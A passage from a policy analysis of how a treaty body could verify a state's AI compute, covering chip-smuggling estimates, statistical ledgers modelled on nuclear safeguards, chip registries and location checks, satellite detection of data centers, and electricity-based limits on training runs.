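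An analyst can still compare a transit country's imports with the chips installed there. Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI lists the missing 50,000 chips, equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, as possibly diverted to China, whose government controls neither the import figure nor Nvidia's count.

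If those chips did go to China, the transit country's ledger is too high because it omits a re-export, and China's is too low by the same amount. These errors cancel in the world total, so a treaty body that built ledgers for all countries together could check whether they add up to world production, which is easier to estimate than any one country's stock.

False descriptions are harder to correct. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reported that officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport had seized 30 AI servers that the shipper had declared as electric components. A search for the right product code would have missed them. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched for shipments that named restricted Nvidia chips and found 50 that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and China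 between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in all, less than half a percent of the gap Juniewicz found, though C4ADS says its count almost certainly understates the trade. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that some of the high-value records lacked weights or freight costs and gave suspiciously round import values. Chips may also travel to another country for testing and come back, so an analyst who adds up every crossing will count some of them twice.

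### Domestic production

Outsiders cannot read a Chinese chipmaker's production records, so they estimate its output from the parts it needs. An AI chip combines logic, which does the arithmetic, with fast memory. The scarce part in China is a stacked type of memory called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025 and projects 1.5 million for 2026. The 2026 output would equal about 880,000 Nvidia H100s in computing power, because a current Ascend chip does only about half as many operations per second.

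The estimate for 2026 adds up the chips that each supply of memory could support:

- 750,000 chips with slower, non-HBM memory that Chinese factories already make in quantity
- 430,000 chips with HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025
- 240,000 chips with Chinese-made HBM
- 80,000 chips with more smuggled HBM

The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the figure of 750,000 also comes from a press report about Huawei's plans, and the two reports may share a source. Counting HBM does not help with those 750,000 chips, which don't use it.

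The supply of Chinese HBM is also doubtful. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer can yet produce HBM in volume, that the prospectus of the leading candidate, CXMT, lists no HBM project, and that Huawei does not say who makes its own HBM. If the Chinese supply is negligible, the estimate would fall by 240,000 chips, or about 120,000 H100-equivalents. An analyst also has to add the output of other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, which the Huawei figure excludes.

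The output of the factories that make the logic gives a second estimate. The logic in Huawei's Ascend 950 is two pieces of silicon of about 400 square millimeters each, and a standard 300 mm wafer has room for roughly 140 such pieces. If 30,000 wafers went through the factory in a year and half the pieces worked, Huawei could build about 1,050,000 chips. If 40% worked, the number would be 840,000, and if 60% worked, it would be 1,260,000. The wafer count and percentages are illustrative, but with a range like this, a foreign analyst who knew the exact number of wafers would still be uncertain about the number of chips by about 20% in either direction.

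Foreign parts make it harder to separate domestic production from smuggling. A teardown found that Huawei's leading Ascend chip of 2025 contained logic from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. A chip that Huawei assembles with smuggled memory counts as domestic production, and an analyst who also lists it as smuggled counts it twice.

### Smuggled chips

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Center for a New American Security, 2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and records the spread of results. The simulation covered two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers and re-export them. In the other,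 smugglers set up working cloud companies abroad, which buy chips in bulk and pass some of them on.

The researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers claimed an average stock of about 1,200 chips per server listing and about 400 per listing for individual cards, which implied about 100,000 H100s in total. CNAS called these data patchy and likely unreliable because sellers can exaggerate their stock or advertise the same chips twice.

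Epoch AI extended the method through 2025 and estimated smuggling from both ends of the trade. At the supply end, it collected allegations that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, had left legitimate channels. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that computing power. Epoch AI reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled the result up to account for undetected cases.

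The estimate depends heavily on the last step, which divides the total left after the discounts by the share of smuggling that investigators detected. In a simplified calculation, if that total were 150,000 H100-equivalents and investigators had detected 25% of all smuggling, which is Epoch AI's median assumption, the true total would be 600,000. It would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 1.5 million at 10%. Epoch AI's full model gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate comes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured it for chips. The study's main text gives the rate's upper bound as 80%, but a footnote gives 60%.

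At the Chinese end of the trade, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000, then allowed for chips that buyers import without a dealer. The median was 700,000 H100-equivalents. Averaging the two models gives 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI notes that averaging skewed distributions this way raises the median and narrows the range, so the range is probably somewhat too narrow.

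| Estimate of smuggling to China | Period | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as Epoch AI converts it | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Aqib Zakaria, ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, projected forward from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took parts of its dealer model from CNAS.

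New cases can also change the estimate for past years. According to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*, The Information alleged in an investigation that a network linked to Megaspeed had helped move about 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Reuters could not verify the allegation. If it is true, this one network moved nearly five times as many chips as Epoch AI had listed under Megaspeed. Analysts would then have to decide how much of the extra smuggling their scaling had already allowed for and how much to add to the estimate.

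### What the estimates give for China

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. Adding the median smuggling estimate brings the total to about 1.9 million, a third of it smuggled. At the top of the smuggling range, most of the country's AI computing power would have come from smuggled chips. Huawei's output for 2026 would add another 880,000.

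Published figures for China's share of world computing vary partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in China, based on customs records and domestic production.

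Another approach estimates a country's chip stock from how much computing it uses. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the demand for AI computing in China and divides it by the share of installed chips operating at any moment. That share is between 10% and 30%, with a central guess of 20%, so the implied stock varies by a factor of three. This approach avoids the uncertainties of smuggling, but changing the share by one percentage point moves the answer by about 186,000 H100-equivalents, which makes it too imprecise to settle a dispute over 100,000 chips.

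### The example state's ledger

The example state has declared 1,000,000 H100-equivalents. An analyst builds the following ledger, in thousands of H100-equivalents, assuming that the state re-exports nothing. The standard error is the typical size of an estimate's error, and the true value lies within one standard error of the estimate about two-thirds of the time.

| Term | Estimate | Standard error |
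|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 800 | 40 |
| Domestic production | +250 | 60 |
| Smuggled chips | +100 | 60 |
| Retirements | −50 | 20 |
| Ledger total | 1,100 | 96 |

Independent errors partly cancel, so the analyst adds their squares and takes the square root:

√(40² + 60² + 60² + 20²) = √9,200 ≈ 96.

The ledger's total is 100,000 H100-equivalents above the declaration, or slightly more than one standard error. If the declaration were accurate, errors in the estimates would still produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. The gap also equals the estimate for smuggling, so private companies may have brought in the extra chips without the government's knowledge. In that case, the declaration would be incomplete but honest.

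Nuclear inspectors face the same statistical problem. At a plant that handles plutonium, they add what came in to the opening stock, subtract what went out, and compare the result with the stock they measure. Measurement errors mean that some material always seems to be missing or in excess. A common standard asks for a 95% detection probability with false alarms in only 5% of checks on an honest plant. The analyst can apply it to the ledger in two steps:

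1. The alarm has to sit high enough that an honest state sets it off only 5% of the time. For errors that follow a normal distribution, that means 1.645 standard errors, or about 158,000 H100-equivalents here.
2. The hidden stock has to be large enough that the gap passes the alarm 95% of the time. It must therefore exceed the alarm level by another 1.645 standard errors.

Together these make about 3.3 standard errors, or about 315,000 H100-equivalents, nearly ten times the 32,500 needed for a 90-day run at the limit. If the state had hidden 32,500, the ledger would trigger an alarm only about 10% of the time, compared with 5% for an honest state. If it had hidden 100,000, the chance of an alarm would be about 27%.

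Inspectors of large nuclear plants have had the same difficulty. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the accounts have a standard error of 1%, the smallest loss that accounting can reliably detect is about 260 kg. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg as potentially enough for one bomb, so inspectors also use cameras and seals.

The width of a published estimate's 90% range equals the smallest gap that meets the standard, because the range runs from 1.645 standard errors below the estimate to 1.645 above it. Epoch AI's 90% range for chips smuggled to China is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, about 40 times what the example run needs. This is only approximate here because the range is lopsided, with a long tail of high values.

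The uncertainty in the example state's estimate of 100,000 smuggled chips, with a standard error of 60,000, should probably be lopsided too, since a state cannot smuggle in fewer than zero chips. The errors in the estimates of smuggling and domestic production may also be correlated. Smugglers who are better at moving chips than analysts think are probably better at moving memory as well, which would raise both figures. With a correlation of 0.5, the ledger's standard error would rise from 96,000 to 113,000, and the smallest reliably detectable gap would rise to about 370,000.

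### Why track chips instead of searching for sites

Despite these errors, Scher and Thiergart argue, for three reasons, that verification should mainly track chips from the factory onward rather than search for secret data centers. First, a training run can be spread over many small sites, and they think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, which draws only about 6 MW. Second, chips are closer to what a treaty would regulate. AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centers' power use when they wrote, and inspecting every large site would take in sensitive government networks unrelated to AI. Third, fewer than 20 factories make the advanced chips, so there are few places to watch. They would still monitor data center construction with the help of satellite images, but they expect tracking chips to be more reliable.

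The argument about factories is strong for a country that buys its chips abroad, because foreign companies can count what they sell to it and foreign governments can stop or inspect the shipments. The argument is much weaker for a state that makes its own chips, since some of the factories are on its territory and under its law. Vendor sales and customs data also don't cover chips that never cross a border.

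In the example ledger, the error is 5% of the total for imports and 24% for domestic production. If the state had made all 1,050,000 of its legally acquired H100-equivalents at home and the error stayed at 24%, the standard error for that term alone would be about 250,000. The smallest reliably detectable gap would then exceed 800,000, or four-fifths of the declared stock. Tracking chips in such a state therefore depends on inspectors being allowed into its factories before it builds up a hidden stock.

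### Registries, location checks and factory audits

A chip registry lists each chip's serial number, owner and location, and records every sale. CNAS recommends a partial version, in which companies would notify the US Commerce Department whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner, so the department could see where the chip is supposed to be. The Gigabyte case suggests how useful this could be, because investigators who had found one rack could trace its first buyer in the vendor's own files. If a treaty body had a complete registry, finding a chip in a country where the registry doesn't list it would be direct evidence of an error or a false report, without any need for statistics. Serial numbers on labels are easy to copy, so the registry should rely on an identity inside the chip where one exists.

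Location checks test whether chips are where the registry lists them. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key it holds, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within a 10-millisecond round trip must be within 1,000 km. A chip in Shanghai is more than 3,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so it could not answer a server there in less than about 35 milliseconds. An owner can delay replies to make a chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer.

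Scher and Thiergart consider the secret key the main weakness. If a state extracted it, a device in Malaysia could respond in place of a chip in China. CNAS proposes a software version that would require owners outside the United States to prove periodically that their chips are not in China as a condition of importing them. According to Fudan University, bills in both houses of Congress in May 2025 would have required location checks on controlled chips. Enforcing American export rules requires only confirming that a chip is not in a forbidden country, whereas verifying a treaty would also require identifying which chips are inside the host state.

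Factory audits cover the chips that the host state makes itself. Inspectors would count the wafers entering the chip factory and the finished chips leaving the packaging plant, where workers attach memory to the processors. Counting finished chips removes the need to estimate how many chips on each wafer worked. Inspectors could also register each chip before it is sold. The host state would have to let them in, and it could still run an undeclared production line elsewhere, though advanced factories are expensive and need specialized equipment that is hard to buy unnoticed.

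The table applies these checks to the example state. The figures are in thousands of H100-equivalents, and the reduced errors are assumptions meant to show which improvements matter.

| Checks in place | Imports error | Domestic error | Smuggling error | Retirement error | Ledger's standard error | Smallest reliably detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 96 | 315 |
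| Location checks | 20 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 69 | 228 |
| Factory audits | 40 | 15 | 60 | 20 | 76 | 251 |
| Location checks and factory audits | 20 | 15 | 20 | 20 | 38 | 124 |
| Both, with inspectors present when chips are scrapped | 20 | 15 | 20 | 5 | 32 | 107 |

Either check alone reduces the smallest detectable gap by less than a third, because the largest remaining error still makes up most of the total error. Both together reduce the gap by about 60%. Even with every check in place, the ledger cannot reliably detect fewer than 107,000 hidden H100-equivalents, over three times the 32,500 that the example run needs. Detecting 32,500 would require a standard error below 10,000, less than 1% of the stock, and outside estimates are far less precise than that.

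A ledger works better for new chips than for old ones. Suppose the example state adds 5% to its stock each quarter, and the analyst can estimate the additions with the same percentage errors as the total. The errors would then be 20 times smaller in absolute terms, and a gap of about 16,000 chips in one quarter would meet the standard. A state that acquired 32,500 undeclared chips in one quarter would probably be detected, unless the evidence arrived too late. The Gigabyte rack, for example, came to light about a year after its delivery. The state could also avoid detection by spreading the purchases over two years, at about 4,000 chips a quarter, or by hiding the chips before the treaty took effect. Inspectors would therefore need to check the first declaration more thoroughly than any later one, by visiting the declared sites and counting the chips in them.

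## Finding data centers from satellite images

The example state's chip ledger lists 100,000 more H100-equivalents than the state declared, but not where they are. Working chips need a building, electricity and cooling, all of which leave traces visible in satellite images. Analysts can use these images to look for undeclared data centers and to estimate how much computing power each site could hold.

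Nuclear inspectors have long used satellite images. The International Atomic Energy Agency routinely uses them to assess what states tell it and to plan its visits, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). The paper suggests that an AI agreement could copy the START nuclear treaties and oblige the parties not to interfere with each other's observation.

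### What a data center looks like from above

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a building with tens of thousands of them has to get rid of tens of megawatts. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group surveys AI data centers, lists three features that together distinguish such a site from a warehouse or factory:

- Cooling equipment stands around the building or on its roof, usually as rectangular units with fans on top.
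- Backup generators, usually diesel, form a row of plain boxes along the side of the building.
- A substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States it usually looks like a gray slab covered in boxes and cables, but in China a rectangular building often encloses it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a data center's main hall as typically the largest building in the area, with a flat, pale roof. If a building of that size has only trucks and loading bays around it, it is probably a warehouse. Sharp images may also show the towers of power lines leading to the substation, though some sites use underground cables.

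Most of these features are visible at a resolution of 50 cm per pixel, but counting small fans takes 30 cm or better. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of 10 meters, which is enough to see cleared land and new roofs.

Analysts rarely find a site by scanning a whole country. Epoch AI, for example, learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, then read that some were in Madison County. Its researchers spotted freshly cleared land there and matched the buildings to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers without such a lead, because the buildings can look too generic. Cost matters less to a treaty body than to a private researcher. At $15 per square kilometer, the low end of commercial prices, imaging 100,000 square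 kilometers once would cost $1.5 million, but someone would still have to interpret the images.

### Estimating capacity at one site

An analyst for the Federation of American Scientists examined an October 2025 image of Colossus, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's company xAI built to train AI models. The analyst identified the main hall by its size, its white roof and the equipment around it, then examined the electricity supply.

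The image shows three substations. The local utility had already published capacities for two of them, 8 MW and 150 MW. The third is about as large as the 150 MW substation, so the analyst inferred that it had the same capacity, for a total of 308 MW. In May 2025 the utility announced capacities of 8, 142 and 150 MW, or 300 MW in all. The estimate was less than 3% too high, but the announcement came before the image, so this was a check against a known answer. The method also needed a published figure for a similar substation, which a secretive state might not provide.

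An analyst who counts only substations will miss any power generated on site. Colossus, for example, also has gas turbines, which analysts can recognize by their round exhaust stacks. Aerial photographs taken in April 2025 showed 35 turbines at the site, while its permits, according to the Federation, covered 15.

Cooling equipment gives a separate estimate. Epoch AI fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which predicts a unit's capacity from its type, floor area and the number and size of its fans. It then calculates:

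IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power that servers and network equipment use. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole site's power capacity to its IT power capacity. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

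Colossus uses both large cooling towers and smaller air-cooled chillers. Epoch AI's estimates of its capacity ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, which includes the published figure of 300 MW. At 1.4 kW per chip, that range corresponds to between 143,000 and 357,000 H100s. Epoch AI put the site at 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025.

The method did much better at a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and Epoch AI's model gave them a total capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document lists their water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. The standard conversion is 3 gallons per minute for each ton of cooling, and a ton of cooling-tower capacity removes 4,396 watts, so the permit implies

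144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW,

which differs from the estimate by less than 1%.

Omaha is one of only two cases in which Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity. Where it had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same data, so the model would probably be somewhat less accurate for unfamiliar sites. Epoch AI's broader analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

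Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for a building of that size. Using several sources reduces this risk. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates of the power per building, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

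These errors limit how well images can expose extra chips at a declared site. In the example state, hiding enough H100s for the run at an average site would raise its load from 100 to about 145 MW. Suppose the errors are lognormal, with 80% of estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true load. To limit false alarms to 5% of honest sites, the analyst would have to set the alarm at an estimated load of about 154 MW. The site with the extra chips would trigger it only about 40% of the time. Testing all 14 declared sites would also carry about a 50% chance of at least one false alarm.

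Comparing images of the same site over time works better, because the model's error largely cancels out. If a site increases its number of cooling units by almost half, an analyst can see the expansion without knowing each unit's exact capacity. But the comparison would miss an expansion finished before the first image, or chips installed in a building with spare cooling.

### How complete the surveys are

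Epoch AI runs the most detailed public survey. As of 6 November 2026, it estimated that its database covered 45% of the world's installed AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 78%. The database includes 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW, most of them in the United States. Epoch AI says its survey could be missing many sites below 100 MW that together hold significant computing power.

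It is easier to identify who owns chips than to locate them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of where enforcement of AI agreements would break down, uses earlier Epoch AI data on 20.2 million chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company, but the facilities it had located held only 15% of the total.

Coverage of China is particularly limited. Globaia's *The Build-out* reports that only three of the 86 sites in an earlier version of the database were Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of open sources. American local governments often publish permits that list a site's generators and planned buildings, and Epoch AI gets much of its information from these documents.

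Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describe two large Chinese sites in Inner Mongolia that hold an estimated 81,000 and 123,000 H100-equivalents. Together they hold about a tenth of the 1.9 million that Epoch AI's figures implied China had at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* reported a Chinese site several times larger than either, but the source did not disclose its location. Governments have better satellites than private researchers, so foreign intelligence agencies could know at least as much as the public record shows.

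The images can also be months old. At the end of October 2026, Epoch AI had only four high-resolution images of the Ulanqab site, the latest from early May, and seven of Horinger, the latest from August. Researchers can order new images, but the cost adds up and clouds can block the view. Globaia's figures for months between two images are linear interpolations. A state could fill a finished hall with chips and complete a 90-day run between two images.

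Construction gives much more warning. At Horinger, land clearing began in October 2023 and the first building was operating by June 2025, about 20 months later. At Ulanqab the gap was about 15 months, although Epoch AI estimated the opening date by assuming that equipment installation took three months after the structure was complete. Across Epoch AI's survey, the time from construction to operation ranged from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

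Satellite images can show construction before a data center is announced, and can contradict the developer's later reports of progress. The Federation of American Scientists found construction yards at the site of the Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates in an image from May 2024, five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the project. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel appeared to be only nearing completion in August. A treaty body could check a state's reported opening dates in the same way.

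Satellite images give less warning if a state converts an existing building, and none if the site predates the treaty. A finished building may also stand empty. Tom's Hardware judged that China could put up a 1 GW building much faster than it could produce the chips to fill it.

### Whether a state could hide a large site

Epoch AI argues in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that the massive chillers of a large data center are hard to hide. But Baker and colleagues count satellite images among the methods that a state could clearly circumvent even if inspectors used them well. Much of this disagreement disappears once we specify the size of the site and the builder's behavior.

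| Source | Size of site | Builder's behavior | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Largest AI sites, often hundreds of MW | Ordinary commercial construction | Cooling equipment is hard to hide |
| Federation of American Scientists | At least 50 to 100 MW | Ordinary commercial construction | Features are recognizable, but finding a site usually takes a lead |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Above or below about 10 MW | No deliberate concealment | Detection is reliable above 10 MW and may fail below it |
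| Baker and colleagues | Thousands of chips, or several MW and up | A state determined to hide the site | Images are only a supplement |

Epoch AI mostly studies companies that have no reason to hide their data centers and often announce them. Some of these buildings are still hard to recognize from above. Amazon's standard data center, for example, can house tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space. Baker and colleagues consider a harder case, in which a government plans construction around what satellites can see.

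They still think the images are useful because hiding a data center from satellites raises costs and the risk that an insider will reveal it. For example, a state that built its data center underwater would probably need one of the few companies that have done this before, and the company's staff could become witnesses. More ordinary disguises would also cost more and involve more people.

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 MW. They equate this to 10,000 H100s, though at 1.4 kW per chip it would be about 7,000. The example run needs 45 MW, so good images of the right place would probably show the site if the state built it in the ordinary way. A determined state might avoid detection for long enough to finish one run, for example by splitting it among five 9 MW sites, each below the limit. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute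 Governance?*, warns that advances in training across scattered hardware weaken the common assumption that the largest training runs need big, detectable clusters.

### Look-alikes and what images cannot show

Most large data centers do not train AI models. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centers from others, and note that analysts may struggle even to tell a data center from other industrial buildings. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that in 2023 China had 633 large and hyperscale data centers but only 60 "intelligent computing" centers, its term for sites built for AI.

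With so many ordinary sites, even a fairly accurate method would flag more ordinary sites than AI centers. Suppose an analyst recognized 80% of the AI centers and mistook 15% of the other sites for AI centers. The analyst would flag 48 AI centers and 95 ordinary sites, so only about a third of the flags would be correct. These accuracy rates are hypothetical, and AI centers probably make up a larger share of Chinese sites now than in 2023. But according to Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers*, many data centers in western China still focus on general computing and storage.

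The amount of cooling relative to building size is probably the best visual clue that a site is an AI data center. Huawei's Horinger campus has three zones whose construction began at the same time, but Epoch AI counts only two as AI sites because the third lacks the cooling that AI chips need. Cryptocurrency mines are harder to exclude because they also fill plain buildings with chips that use a lot of power, but they have less need for backup generators because a mine can stop during a power cut. Factories usually have loading bays and may have chimneys or storage tanks.

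Even at a confirmed data center, images do not show which chips are inside, and the type of chip makes a large difference to computing power. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1,180 H100-equivalents per MW of IT power at Colossus 2, xAI's newer site in Memphis, and only about 480 at Horinger, which uses Huawei chips. Analysts usually infer the chip type from the owner and the opening date. This inference is weak if they don't know the owner. For example, Epoch AI labels its identification of ByteDance as the owner and user of the Ulanqab site "speculative".

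Images provide even less information about what the chips are doing. Epoch AI concluded that buildings at Horinger were operating because the images showed colored smears from moving fans and water vapor above some of the cooling towers. Neither sign shows whether the chips were training a new model or serving an old one.

### The example state's undeclared site

Suppose an analyst follows up on a local news report about a new substation in the example state and finds a large building with rows of chillers and generators. It is not among the 14 declared data centers. The cooling equipment suggests a total load of 60 MW, enough for about 43,000 H100s at 1.4 kW each. If the site were full, it could complete a run at the limit in 68 days.

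That number depends on what hardware the data center contains. The table assumes 40% utilization and, for Huawei chips, the density at Horinger plus 10% for cooling and power conversion.

| Equipment inside | Power per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents at 60 MW | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.4 kW | 43,000 | 68 |
| Nvidia B200 | 0.87 kW | 69,000 | 42 |
| Huawei Ascend | 2.3 kW | 26,000 | 112 |
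| Ordinary servers or mining machines | Not applicable | None | Never |

The 60 MW estimate is also uncertain. Given Epoch AI's usual error, there is an 80% chance that the true load is between 43 and 84 MW, enough for 31,000 to 60,000 H100s. If the building is full of H100s, there is about an 85% chance that it has at least the 32,500 needed for a 90-day run. A less efficient building would hold fewer. With a peak PUE of 1.4 instead of the 1.1 assumed above, 60 MW would support only about 34,000.

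At the central estimate of 43,000, a site full of H100s would account for a little under half of the ledger's gap of 100,000. A site full of B200s would account for about two-thirds. The site may also account for none of the gap, because it could be an ordinary cloud data center, which has no AI chips for the state to declare. The analyst can look for evidence of what the site holds.

| Evidence | Would support an undeclared AI site | Would support an innocent explanation |
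|---|---|---|
| Images from the construction period | Foundations laid out for many rows of racks | Loading bays, production lines or storage tanks |
| Cooling equipment | A large capacity for the floor area | A small capacity for the floor area, as at an ordinary cloud site |
| Backup generators | Enough for most of the load | Few or none, as at many mines |
| Signs of operation | Moving fans, water vapor and parked cars | Months without any sign of use |
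| Suppliers' records | Deliveries of equipment for dense AI racks | Deliveries of ordinary servers or factory machinery |
| Mining output | No evidence of mining | Verifiable output that matches the site's power |

No single piece of evidence is decisive. Baker and colleagues note that anyone can quickly check whether cryptocurrency output is genuine, but genuine output does not prove that the mining took place in this building. Idle fans may mean that the chips have not arrived yet. Several pieces of evidence that support the same conclusion would be much stronger, as long as they come from different sources. Heat images could show whether the building is drawing power, and a visit could show what it contains.

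The treaty body should ask the state about the site before revealing its own estimate. It could ask for the operator's name, the type of equipment, the maximum load and the opening date, then compare the answers with images it already holds. If the state reports a 15 MW cloud site that opened last month, but the images show 60 MW of cooling and fans that were running a year ago, it has caught a false statement without knowing what chips are inside.

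## Checking electricity use against declared computing

A satellite image can show roughly how much power a data center could use, but not its actual use. Chips can do only a limited amount of arithmetic per unit of electricity, so a site's measured electricity use limits how much computing it can have done. If a site uses much more electricity than its declared work would need, the difference needs an explanation.

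### From electricity to FLOP

One megawatt-hour (MWh) runs 714 H100s for an hour at 1.4 kW each. At 40% utilization they perform

714 × 989×10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 10^21 FLOP,

so a run at the example state's limit of 10^26 FLOP takes about 98,000 MWh. B200s would need about 61,000 MWh, and Huawei chips as efficient as those at Horinger about 161,000 MWh. To get a true ceiling, the analyst has to assume the most efficient chips the state could own and the highest utilization its developers could reach. Baker and colleagues note that training commonly reaches about 50%, at which B200s would need only 49,000 MWh.

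A ceiling on a site's computing, calculated from its electricity use, can rule out a run at the limit at a small or idle site, but rarely at a large one. A site full of B200s that used 20,000 MWh in a quarter could not realistically have completed such a run. The example state's declared fleet uses about 3 million MWh a quarter at full load, enough for 31 of them. At a large site, the analyst therefore has to estimate how much of the electricity went into computing, and three things make that estimate uncertain.

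Idle chips use power too. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) reports that a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York drew 1.8 kW when idle, which was 21% of its 8.4 kW maximum in a stress test. The share is probably higher for a whole site, because storage, network equipment and some of the cooling run even when the chips are idle.

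Cooling adds an overhead that varies with the weather and the building's design. If a site draws 140 MW from the grid, about 127 MW reaches the computing equipment when the overhead is 10%, but only 100 MW when it is 40%.

Electricity use depends on the type of work as well as the type of chip. Servers training language models drew up to 7.8 kW on average, about 76% of their rated 10.2 kW, while one training a small image classifier drew 4.6 kW. An operator could truthfully describe both as busy. Estimates based on rated power differed from the measured figures by 27% to 37%, while Newkirk and colleagues' model, which uses the amount of computation, was off by 11.4%. At 7.8 kW per server plus a tenth for cooling, an H100 in training draws about 1.07 kW, and the run at the limit would take only about 75,000 MWh.

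### Heat images and generator emissions

Satellites can photograph heat without the host state's permission. Landsat, the American public program, records it in pixels 100 meters across, small enough for several to cover a large hall. But a data center loses most of its heat as warm air or water vapor, which these images do not measure. A roof 10°C warmer than its surroundings radiates only about 60 watts more per square meter, or 6 MW for ten hectares of roof. Two sites with the same load could also look quite different, depending on their cooling systems. An analyst can use heat images to tell a working site from an empty one, and perhaps to notice a large change at one site over time, but not to tell 100 MW from 126 MW.

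Images from aircraft are sharper. In 2025 the mayor of Memphis said that xAI was running only 15 of the 35 gas turbines at its Colossus site. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit, then published aerial thermal images in which 33 were hot. The images showed which turbines were running, but not how much power each produced. Taking them required a flight over the site, which a host state could forbid.

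Exhaust from on-site generators is a second sign of electricity use. A gas turbine emits roughly half a ton of carbon dioxide per MWh, so a site that generated 126 MW this way would emit about 63 tons an hour. Satellites have measured the plumes of individual power stations, but mostly of coal plants that emit ten or more times as much. Nitrogen dioxide is easier to see from space, but in a city much of it comes from traffic. Measuring either gas doesn't help with a site that takes all its power from the grid.

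### Grid data

A grid operator knows the load of every large customer. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports that utilities compare planned with actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. Averaging such records over a quarter would give the load needed for the conversion to FLOP.

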